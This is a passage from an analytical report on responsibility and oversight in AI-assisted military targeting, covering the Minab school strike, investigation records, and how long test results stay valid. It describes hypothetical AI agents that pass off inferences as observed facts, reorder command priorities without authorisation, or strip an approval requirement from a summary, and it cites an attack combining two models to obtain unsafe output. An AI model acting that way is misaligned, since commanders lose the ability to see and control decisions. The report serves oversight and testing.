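In the drilling rig case, suppose the commander accepted the software's confidence and saw a 7 per cent chance that the vehicle was harmless. The commander's degree of blame for the drillers' deaths would be 0.07. If the commander should have asked about the message, and the answer would have raised that chance to 50 per cent, the degree of blame rises to 0.5. The hard part is deciding what the commander should have known. Chockler and Halpern also leave out the person's intentions and available alternatives, though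 they consider both necessary for a moral judgement.

### What people feel when they give or take orders

None of these calculations involves asking people how responsible they feel, yet a person who feels little responsibility may take less care. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people share a decision with a machine, often unconsciously, to protect themselves from guilt.

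The best-known experiments on orders involve no AI. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, only one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and the agent obeyed. Each shock earned the agent €0.05, and the commander earned the same amount if she had ordered it.

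The researchers asked participants how responsible they had felt. They also indirectly measured agency, the sense of being the author of an action. Participants heard a tone a fraction of a second after each key press and estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay after a voluntary movement than after an involuntary one, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

| Role | Responsibility rating | Average estimated delay |
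|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 milliseconds |
| Agent obeying orders | 41% | 487 milliseconds |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 milliseconds |
| Commander only watching | Not reported | 475 milliseconds |

Obeying orders more than halved the agents' sense of responsibility. Commanders said they felt highly responsible, but their time estimates were almost the same as when they had only watched. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have reported what they knew they ought to feel. They also recognise a simpler explanation for the time estimates. Commanders spoke their orders instead of pressing the key, and moving one's own hand contributes to the effect on those estimates.

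In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key. Agents' ratings again fell, from 83 per cent when they chose freely to 37 per cent under orders. Ratings were almost the same, at 36 per cent, when a computer randomly altered the commander's orders on the way.

The experiments do not show that commanding others makes people harsher. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks than they gave when choosing for themselves (31.6 out of 60, against 29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.3, against 36.3).

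Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran the shock task with officer cadets and privates in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. Because the experimenter gave the orders, the study could test how soldiers respond to orders but not how a military commander feels about giving them.

### Felt responsibility with AI advice

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each participant played a drone operator deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. Some cases were clear, while others required weighing the military gain against possible harm to civilians or infrastructure. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without AI advice, which appeared after they had read the details.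 After each decision, they saw its outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 (none) to 100 (full).

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small. AI advice lowered the average responsibility rating by about six points on a 200-point scale, and the shorter deadline lowered it by less than three. Participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. They gave their ratings after seeing whether the decision had turned out well, which could have affected how responsible they felt.

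Salatino and colleagues had expected haste to make people rely more on the AI, but the only significant effect they report on decisions to attack is that of the type of case. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of cases where an attack was clearly right, 60 per cent of difficult cases and 2 per cent of cases where it was clearly wrong. The researchers do not report how often participants followed wrong advice. The experiment therefore shows that people felt slightly less responsible with AI, but not that they decided less carefully. The trainee officers in Dobos and colleagues' study gave AI labels little weight, which is another reason not to assume that moral buffering changes what people do.

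Another experiment from the group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), found that stated responsibility fell when participants worked with either of two AIs, but the indirect measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations. Evaluators should not treat the two measures as interchangeable.

A timing measure can't show whether an officer thought properly about a particular strike. The difference for agents under orders averaged 50 milliseconds over many trials, and attention or movement could have contributed to it. Brain recordings have similar limits. In earlier work that Caspar and colleagues describe, people acting under orders had a weaker brain response to the tone that accompanied a shock. This suggests orders changed how they processed the result of their action, but a weaker response doesn't show that someone broke a rule, made a worse decision or deserves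 less blame.

For the example cell, a short question after each decision about how responsible members feel would be cheaper than a brain recording and easier to interpret. Evaluators should ask it before members learn the outcome, and compare the answers with what each member checked. They should be concerned if members report feeling less responsible and also stop opening the source records.

### Blaming the wrong AI

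People who feel responsible for correcting a mistake may still correct the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They analysed data from 26 video-game players, who each commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, and a game could last seven minutes. They could watch the battle develop but saw their final score only when the game ended.

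The timing of the defence affected the score most. Launching defensive aircraft late and gradually produced the best results, but the defence adviser favoured launching them early and together. After a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from an early attack launch to a late one. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, because players adjusted their use of the attack adviser when the defence was the bigger problem.

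That interpretation rests on how players changed their strategy, not on whom they said they blamed. Both advisers drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed the attack also kept more aircraft for defence. Parakh and Feigh think players may have blamed a weak defence for their losses. If so, players identified the right problem but chose a poor solution. The games also varied in difficulty, which makes it harder to tell what players learned from each result.

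Evaluators could test the idea more directly with the example cell, which relies on a vision model to label vehicles and on other software to connect them with intercepted messages. They could plant an error in only one of the two, report the damage an hour later and ask each member separately which had failed. They could then observe which component the cell trusts less. If the label was right and the message was old, but the analyst starts rejecting good labels, the cell will miss real targets and still accept old messages. A member who guesses between two components will be right half the time, so evaluators would need to plant many such errors before concluding that a cell can diagnose them.

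### Small influence, full accountability

A person can have little causal influence on an outcome yet feel very responsible and be fully accountable for it. These can legitimately differ because influence depends on how much the person's actions changed the outcome, feeling responsible is a state of mind, and accountability depends on the duties the person took on and the institution's rules.

A commander with excellent software may rightly follow almost all of its recommendations and so have a very small average causal share. The commander still accepted the duty to stop a bad strike and had the authority to do so. If low influence were an excuse, following the software without thinking would be the safest way to avoid punishment. Feelings of guilt are also a poor measure of responsibility, because an analyst may feel guilty for years about a label that nobody could have known was wrong,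 while a colleague who skipped a required check feels nothing.

Douer and Meyer stress the opposite danger, that an institution will blame people for outcomes they had little power to change. Their example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and the chief executive resigned. They ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many false alarms such systems produce. Their proposed measure of reasonableness would compare ignoring the warning with the other options, using only what people knew at the time.

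The argument is strongest when a person lacked the means to do the job. Suppose the chart requires the analyst to check every message, but each check takes three minutes and a new recommendation arrives every minute. The analyst will fail at least two thirds of the time. They should still have to explain which checks they skipped and whether they told anyone, but whoever set that pace should also have to answer for it, even if they never saw the drilling rig. Legal responsibility is a separate question, as is the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly answer for what a machine helped to decide.

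## Can an investigator establish afterwards who decided what?

If somebody set a pace that left the analyst no time to check messages, an investigator has to identify that person before anyone can hold them accountable. Observers can watch the order pass down during an exercise, but investigators of a real strike have to start with records and memories. Little may emerge. Nine months after the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, for example, the public still does not know who decided what.

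### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. According to ProPublica, Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. An American official said a preliminary assessment also found the United States at fault, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). President Trump initially blamed Iran, and as of July his administration had not directly accepted blame, according to an Associated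 Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and its site had once been part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). But the two had been separate for years. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017.

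Officials have mainly blamed old intelligence. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school was on preselected lists of verified targets, allegedly because of outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had reportedly questioned that information as early as 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note identifying the site as a school and a delay in the agency's move to a newer database.

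The Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts telling staff to verify old information again, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the military has published nothing that would confirm or refute their accounts.

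Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that people normally review a preselected target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one. A reviewer who saw only the current image, beside an entry describing a military base, would have had little reason to do so.

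### Did AI cause the strike?

Critics quoted by Klare blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors in Iran generally. O'Connor, summarising press reports that cite American officials, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes at Minab, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The claim about Minab goes back at least to a September Bloomberg report about Central Command staff, cited in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

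Albergotti's sources blamed people for the strike on the compound at Minab. They said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades. They thought AI might even have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school. But they spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before the inquiry had reported.

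Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also denies that AI picks targets. Palantir makes Maven, so he has an obvious interest in saying so, and his own figures give some cause for concern. Stan reports his claim that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that cuts staff time per strike from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar was describing planning, and other people may review the results, but they would have to work at a comparable speed.

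heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an analysis that falls between these positions. Maven is said to have taken over the wrong classification from a military database, and nobody verified it before it entered a very fast targeting process. On this account no language model made the error, but software helped it travel. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts Minab in a series with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

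The public evidence best supports outdated intelligence as an explanation for the strike, and it supports bypassed warnings fairly well. It does not show that AI caused the strike. Over-reliance on AI is harder to establish, because an investigator would need to know what the software told staff and whether they would have checked more carefully without it.

If CNN's sources are right, part of the failure was that people overrode a correct warning from the software, apparently from haste and not from distrust. This is the opposite of automation bias, and an exercise that plants only wrong AI outputs would miss it. The example cell should also receive some correct warnings that are inconvenient to obey, so that observers can see who dismisses them and on whose authority.

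### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

In March Hegseth announced a command investigation, often called an AR 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that such an inquiry is administrative. An officer interviews those involved, examines documents, and makes findings and recommendations, but must pass any evidence of a crime to criminal investigators. The commander who appoints the officer also writes the order that sets the questions.

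Hegseth said a general from outside Central Command would lead the inquiry. According to Cohen, the general submitted a report in April to Central Command, which had kept it since. An American official said in July that the case needed more examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Other sources told Cohen that the command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the interviews could have helped commanders still ordering strikes.

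These sources also said the military had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence about a strike. The official replied that the inquiry replaced that stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the biggest risk depends more on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than on whether a person or a machine gave it.

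On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, according to O'Connor. The investigating officer came from outside the command that carried out the strike, but that command controls the report.

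Even a published report could be weak. A study of more than 200 American investigations into civilian harm, cited by Just Security, found that the military often relied on flawed or outdated records and seldom interviewed survivors or visited the site. An investigator of the Minab strike who trusted the targeting database would repeat the mistake that led to it.

Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Whether he is right depends partly on what records the military kept. A military can find out in advance whether its records are good enough.

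### What an inquiry needs to know

Just Security lists questions that an appointment order should contain, such as what the intended target was, what precautions staff took and why any error in identification occurred. None covers what information software presented, or to whom. The table adds the records that an inquiry into AI-supported decisions would need and pairs each with the corresponding uncertainty at Minab.

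| Record | What it would settle about the drilling rig | What the public does not know about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data used, with dates, and software version | Whether the software had the message's true time | Which version of the target entry staff used, and who last checked it |
| What each person's screen showed | Whether the commander could see the message's age | Whether those who approved the strike saw the warnings |
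| Options and information filtered out | Whether the software discarded the option to keep watching | Why the analyst's earlier doubts did not stop the strike |
| Time spent on the item | Whether the analyst played the whole video | How long the final reviewers had |
| Objections, and the answers to them | Whether the legal adviser asked about the message | Whether anyone objected to bypassing the warnings |
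| Orders, limits and settings | Who chose the confidence level and the pace | Who decided that speed mattered more than checking |

Staff have to save most of these records at the time. An investigator could in principle run the software again, but would need the same version, data and settings. A language model can also give a different summary each time, so the cell must keep the summary that people read. Rerunning the software is harder once it has been replaced. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's Claude, a language model that had been part of Maven when the war began. Checking the Claude output staff saw in February would now depend on saved copies or an archived version of the model.

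The systems also need a common clock. If the clock on the analyst's computer runs a minute ahead of the commander's, a warning that the analyst's computer logged 30 seconds before an approval will seem to have arrived 30 seconds after it, and an investigator could wrongly clear the commander.

### A click is not a judgement

Most software with an approval button can record when it was pressed and from which account. This is useful, but it doesn't establish who pressed the button or how carefully they considered the strike. The log entry would be the same whether the commander studied the strike and judged it sound, the commander approved it while talking on the telephone, or a deputy approved it from the commander's terminal.

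A simple calculation shows how little one click reveals. Suppose that an investigator thinks it equally likely that the commander was reading the recommendations or was approving everything unread. The software is right 95 per cent of the time. A commander who reads approves every correct recommendation and one wrong one in five, or 96 per cent of the total. One who doesn't read approves them all. After an approval,

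odds that the commander was not reading = earlier odds × (chance a non-reader approves ÷ chance a reader approves)

The second ratio is 1 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.04, so the click raises the probability that the commander was not reading from 50 per cent to only 51. If the investigator knows that the recommendation was wrong, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, and the probability rises to 83 per cent. But a careful commander would also approve one wrong strike in five, so a single bad approval does not prove carelessness.

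Timing helps a little. A commander who approves a target two seconds after opening the summary can't have read it carefully, though they may have already discussed the target. But a screen left open for five minutes doesn't show that the commander spent that time considering the decision. Requiring a written reason, as Talbert proposes, gives an investigator more to work with if the reasons are specific. An investigator can check "Launcher seen on video, message from this morning". If the commander pastes "valid military target" into 60 boxes, the requirement adds a step without recording why each target was approved.

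Minab may be a serious example. The Office of Senator Kaine says the school was on lists of *verified* targets. Someone presumably entered that status, but the label does not show who checked the site, when they did so, or whether they knew of the doubts raised in 2019. Each later reader could reasonably have assumed that someone else had checked.

### A mock investigation

An exercise can test the records as well as the people. In a mock investigation, people who did not watch the exercise try to reconstruct the decisions from its records, and evaluators compare their account with that of the observers who were in the room. Real investigators had to reconstruct the last seven minutes before the Vincennes fired, and air accident investigators reconstruct events with flight recorders. The advantage of an exercise is that somebody already knows most of what happened. The following design illustrates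 how an army might run a mock investigation.

Before the session, the evaluators write a set of questions to be answered for every planted error. The questions include who first had the evidence on screen, who noticed it, whom they told, who could still have stopped the strike and who made the final decision. Observers answer from what they see and hear. The members of the cell say privately what they knew, before they are told which outputs were false.

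The investigators come from another unit. They first receive only the approval log and answer every question, or state that they cannot tell. They then receive the screen recordings and answer again, and finally the voice recordings. In a hypothetical session with 40 questions, the results might be:

| Records available | Right | Wrong | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval log | 14 | 16 | 10 |
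| Log and screens | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Log, screens and voices | 33 | 4 | 3 |

If every answer is one of the four members or "nobody", guessing would produce about eight right answers, so 14 is a poor score. The wrong answers are more serious than the blanks, because a confident mistake can end the career of someone who did their job.

Suppose in the drilling rig case the legal adviser asks aloud how old the message is. The targeting officer replies that it is fine, and the commander, who is reading another summary, hears neither of them. The log contains three approvals and no objection. An investigator with only the log might conclude that the adviser stayed silent, and recommend a reprimand. An investigator who also had the voice recording would find that the adviser asked the right question and that the targeting officer answered it without passing it on to the commander.

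An army can compare the stages to see which records are worth keeping. In the example, adding screen recordings cut wrong answers by ten. Adding voice recordings then cut them by only two more, but it let investigators answer seven questions they previously could not. An army that could keep only one type would also need to test voice recordings first, since they might have provided some of the same benefit as the screen recordings.

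Evaluators should use at least two teams of investigators, working separately. If the teams read the same records and name different people, the records leave too much to interpretation. Evaluators could also tell only one team that the strike killed civilians. People who know an outcome often think the signs were clearer than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If the informed team judges the commander's conduct careless and the other team judges it reasonable, knowledge of the outcome is probably influencing the verdict.

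In a last stage, the investigators could interview the cell. Interviews can fill gaps, but people can misremember, as the Vincennes crew did about the airliner's altitude. Evaluators should therefore count how many correct answers the investigators change to wrong ones after the interviews.

The observers' account is incomplete either way, because they cannot see private doubts. Mock investigators also have nothing to fear from their own conclusions. In the study that Just Security describes, a retired member of the military said that the command environment shapes what a commander considers worth investigating. A good result would show that honest investigators could trace the decisions, but a real inquiry might still fail because nobody asked the right question or released the answer.

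### Who should answer for it?

Knowing who decided what doesn't settle who is legally responsible, because under the doctrine of command responsibility a commander can be criminally liable for war crimes committed by subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies to a military commander who had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court but recognises the doctrine.

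The doctrine depends on somebody below the commander committing a crime. If the analyst honestly mistakes the drilling rig for a launcher, the analyst has probably committed no crime, and software cannot commit one. A commander can still be liable for their own conduct. Just Security points out that American policy treats feasible precautions as a legal requirement, and that a deliberate or reckless failure to take them is itself a war crime. If senior commanders bypassed warnings before Minab, their liability would depend largely on what they knew about the warnings and how many other checks they were relying on.

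The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought nobody could be if the weapon was truly autonomous, because its programmers cannot foresee everything it will learn to do, its commander does not control which target it chooses, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

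Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose for themselves, so the argument does not apply directly to software that waits for approval. But it may nearly apply if a commander approves recommendations without the time or means to examine them. The approval makes the commander formally responsible, though they may have almost as little control over the choice as in Sparrow's case.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. On this view, the danger is that institutions will hold the wrong person responsible for the strike.

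Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already know how to share responsibility for agents whose actions they do not fully control. A general does not choose where each soldier aims, but answers for the soldiers' orders, training and limits. Developers, commanders and civilian leaders can likewise answer for sending a system into battle and the conditions in which it operates.

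This reply works well when a commander understands the system and can restrict it. A commander who knows that the software treats old messages as current, and uses it anyway at 60 recommendations an hour, has little ground to object to being held responsible for the drilling rig case. The reply is weaker if the developers hid the fault, or if higher command imposed both the software and the pace. Schulzke's approach can still place responsibility further up, but only if an investigator can find out who made those choices.

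Tests can help with the factual parts of this dispute. To examine Sparrow's premise about control, evaluators can ask commanders before a session which kinds of target the software is likely to get wrong, then compare their predictions with its errors. They can also check whether the limits commanders set change what the cell strikes. If commanders can neither predict nor restrict the software, there is a stronger case for blaming whoever gave it to them instead of blaming them for its particular mistakes.

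A mock investigation could test for Elish's crumple zone. A controller playing a senior officer would order the confidence threshold lowered, tripling the list and leaving the analyst 20 seconds for each item. The analyst then misses the drilling rig. The evaluators know that the order took away the time to check, because they arranged it. If eight of ten investigators name the analyst as mainly at fault and only two name the senior officer, either the records omit the order or the investigators are looking too low in the chain. Giving another ten investigators the same file with the order clearly included would show which explanation is right.

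No test can settle whether it is fair to punish a commander who did everything reasonable and still approved a terrible strike. Australian doctrine holds commanders answerable regardless of fault, whereas a criminal court would usually require fault to convict. An army may have good reason to relieve such a commander even if they committed no crime.

### When everybody knows the tape is running

Recording everything could harm the cell's work. People who expect a lawyer to read their words may raise trivial doubts to protect themselves, or stop raising serious ones because a written doubt would embarrass a superior. They might also hold the important conversations off the record, which would leave investigators with a tidy but misleading file. An enemy who obtained detailed records would also learn how the cell chooses its targets.

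An exercise could measure how strong this objection is. Organisers would tell half the cells that only researchers can listen to the recordings, and the other half that their own commanding officer can. If the second group voices fewer doubts about the same planted errors, or takes much longer over correct targets, the records are impairing some of the judgement they were meant to document.

One remedy is to separate learning from punishment. After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal inquiry, whose report it can publish. The same arrangement for targeting would let an analyst admit to skipping checks without immediately supplying evidence for a court martial. But confidentiality could keep the facts from the bereaved families at Minab, who have a strong claim to know what happened, and other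 commanders would learn nothing from a report that stayed inside Central Command.

Records can also shift blame towards junior staff because they cover their work in more detail. An analyst's opened videos, clicks and pauses leave a record, but there may be none of a senior officer saying in a meeting that the list must be ready by morning. According to accounts of Minab given to CNN, senior commanders decided to bypass the warnings, so an inquiry that examined only the people who maintained the database or carried out the strike would miss that decision.

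Senior officers' choices should be recorded as carefully as analysts', with a named and dated entry for each change to the confidence threshold, the deadline or the required checks. Anyone who dismisses a software alert about old intelligence, including a general, should have to give a reason. This takes far less effort than recording every analyst's screen, because a senior officer changes such settings a few times a day while the cell handles hundreds of items. Senior officers may like it less, because it would make them easier to identify.

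## How long does a test result hold once the software, staff or tempo changes?

A dated record of changes to the confidence threshold, the deadline and the required checks would also show evaluators when a cell stopped resembling the one they tested. Suppose the example cell passes a demanding test in March, at 12 recommendations an hour. By June it has a new vision model, a new analyst and a new commander, and the software is sending 60 recommendations an hour. Nobody has withdrawn the March result, but it came from different people using different software at a fifth of the pace.

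### Eight assumptions behind a test result

In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined what military testers assume when they rely on such results. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices, including methods, metrics and required procedures. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test. The table applies these assumptions to the example cell.

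| Assumption | What could break it in the example cell |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into groups and sample each group | Two requests to move a drone look alike, but one leaves a patrol without cover |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The software searches a database that nobody used in the test |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | Another unit's drones join the network |
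| Repeated trials vary around a stable pattern | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The software's memory grows, but its version number stays the same |
| The system's goal stays fixed | The software starts to favour quick strikes over certain ones |
| Parts that work separately also work together | One program's guess becomes another program's fact |
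| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | The commander has one minute for each item |

Testers need these assumptions to predict behaviour in the field from a test result. Suppose they claim that the cell will stop strikes based on old intelligence because it stopped 11 out of 12 in a March test. They also need an argument that the test resembled the cell's present work in the ways that matter. If that argument fails, the March result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

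Richard and colleagues think that AI agents weaken the argument. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, like the agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network project. It chooses its own sources and tools, so testers can't list all its inputs beforehand. It keeps a memory, so the same version can behave differently in June than in March. It also delegates work to other agents, often in ordinary written language. An error can seem more authoritative each time one agent passes it to the next.

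This reasoning is plausible but untested. Richard and colleagues compared the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods and ran no experiments in a command post. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also left supervisability, the last assumption in the table, to research on human subjects. Their study gives good reason to doubt an old result for a cell that uses agents, but it cannot show how quickly the cell gets worse.

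### Decisions that move without an order

Some of the study's fictional cases show how an agent can change a chain of command without anyone ordering the change. In one, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of nearby ships and aircraft. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent hands over its own inferences along with the sensors' observations, without marking which is which.

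In the example cell, the software might guess overnight that a parked vehicle belongs to a rocket unit, and the morning analyst might mistake this guess for something a drone had recorded. The outgoing analyst used to decide whether the evidence was good enough to treat as fact when writing the handover notes. Now the software makes that decision, and the incoming analyst may not know it does.

Evaluators could test this by planting a false inference in the software's memory during one shift and seeing whether anyone on the next shift asks where it came from. Wiping the memory every morning would prevent the problem but defeat the purpose of having one. Developers could instead label each item with its source when the software stores it, although Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom do.

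Another agent in the study coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. Suppose it moves rocket launchers above radar stations on the priority list, and subordinate units receive new tasks. It may have responded to fresh intelligence or misread what the senior commander wanted, and the new list looks the same either way. The software has now decided what matters most in place of the senior commander, who may not know. The example cell's commander will probably assume the list came from the senior commander.

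To test this, evaluators could give the agent a sound reason to change priorities in one session and a subtly altered copy of the commander's instructions in another. They would then ask both commanders why the list had changed. If neither can tell the sessions apart, the army could require the senior commander to approve each reordering, though this would lose some of the speed that justified using the agent.

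In the third case, a coalition partner joins with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authorisation. This changes who exchanges information with whom, perhaps without any say from the partner's national authorities, though engineers may see it as only one more connection. Suppose the partner's staff agree to a strike by their aircraft, subject to approval from their capital, and the coalition's software shortens this to "partner agrees". The decision to release the aircraft has then moved from an official in the capital to the software that wrote the summary. The strike may go ahead without the official's knowledge, and the example cell's commander may not know that it needed the official's approval.

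Testing the partner's software separately would not expose this. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two AI models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment involved deliberate misuse, so it is only loosely comparable to a coalition headquarters, but it shows that a combination can fail even if its parts pass. The new test should therefore include the partner's staff and someone playing the official who grants approval.

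### What should trigger a new test?

Testers normally reopen a result when somebody declares a change to the software. The watch handover and the reordered priorities involve no such change, so an army would need other triggers. The following ones are illustrative:

| What changes | Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A new model, tool or source of data | Its accuracy, and whether the cell still catches its errors |
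| Memory | The software answers old cases differently from a copy of the tested version | Handovers between shifts and the sources of stored items |
| Staff | A new commander, or half the cell replaced since the last test | Whether doubts still reach the commander |
| Authority | A new limit on civilian harm, or a new coalition partner | Who asks for permission, and whom they ask |
| Workload | More recommendations an hour than in the test | Which checks the cell skips |

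A model that is better overall still needs testing because it may be worse at particular tasks. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites results from the evaluator METR. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A cell that had learned where the old model went wrong might look for the new model's mistakes in the wrong places.

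Changes in memory are harder to notice. To detect them, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and occasionally giving it the same inputs as the version in use. The two will sometimes disagree by chance, so evaluators need to know how often that happens. If two fresh copies disagree on about four cases in every 100, chance would usually produce between zero and eight disagreements per 100, and 15 would be a good reason to investigate. It would not prove that the software had got worse, because its memory might contain something true that the frozen copy lacks. Evaluators should also keep the original copy, since replacing it with a newer one every month could hide a slow decline.

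Staff can also change gradually. If each of the cell's four members serves two years and one leaves every six months, nobody who took the test remains after two years, although three quarters of the cell stayed at each change. The trigger in the table therefore counts replacements since the last test.

### Expiry dates and named owners

An army can write such limits into the result. The example cell's result might be valid until 30 September for one software version and one commander, at up to 20 recommendations an hour. It would lapse as soon as any of these conditions no longer held. The date matters because some changes will go unnoticed.

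There is no established way to choose an expiry date for a test result. Richard and colleagues leave open how much change in behaviour should lead to a new test or to withdrawing a system. An army could retest its first few cells after three, six and 12 months, then set the expiry date earlier than when their results fell. It should also decide beforehand what happens if a result expires during a war, because a headquarters is unlikely to switch off software it depends on. For example, a cell could drop to 12 recommendations an hour until evaluators can retest it.

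With staged fielding, an army takes less on trust at the start. The example cell's software might first make recommendations that nobody acts on, so evaluators can compare them with the staff's own choices. It could then recommend only targets that a second source has confirmed, and later the full list. The cell would move to the next stage only after meeting a stated standard, and would move back if its results fell at any point while the system was in use.

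Some uncertainty will remain, such as how the cell would cope with an unfamiliar partner. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning this uncertainty to an owner. Nichols, who runs dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby, wants commanders to own every authority and risk, because a person put in a post becomes answerable, unlike an agent. But a commander who cannot restrict the agents could become the scapegoat that Elish warned about. The owner should be someone who can reduce the risk, so whoever ordered 60 recommendations an hour should own the uncertainty about working at that pace.

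### False threats at airports

Expiry dates still leave months between tests. Airports fill a similar gap by testing security screeners while they work. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was false. In the United States, screeners who miss too many of these pictures in a month must take extra training, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

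The method may also help people find real threats. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting extra targets would help. Students searched screens of similar letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of other targets that students found from 68 to 76 per cent, with no significant increase in false alarms. But in another, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. If the same is true of trained analysts, planting mislabelled drilling rigs would help the example cell catch other mislabelled rigs but do little to help it catch old messages.

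High scores can also be misleading. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the false threats. A group of 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some screeners may therefore have caught false threats because the images looked artificial, not because they recognised the weapon or other threat. The researchers still consider the method useful, because screeners found two thirds of the images realistic.

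The American system also had gaps. GAO found that when some airports installed new X-ray machines, incompatible software kept the false images off for an extended period, so the tests stopped just when screeners were getting used to new equipment. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14 per cent of airports sent in no results.

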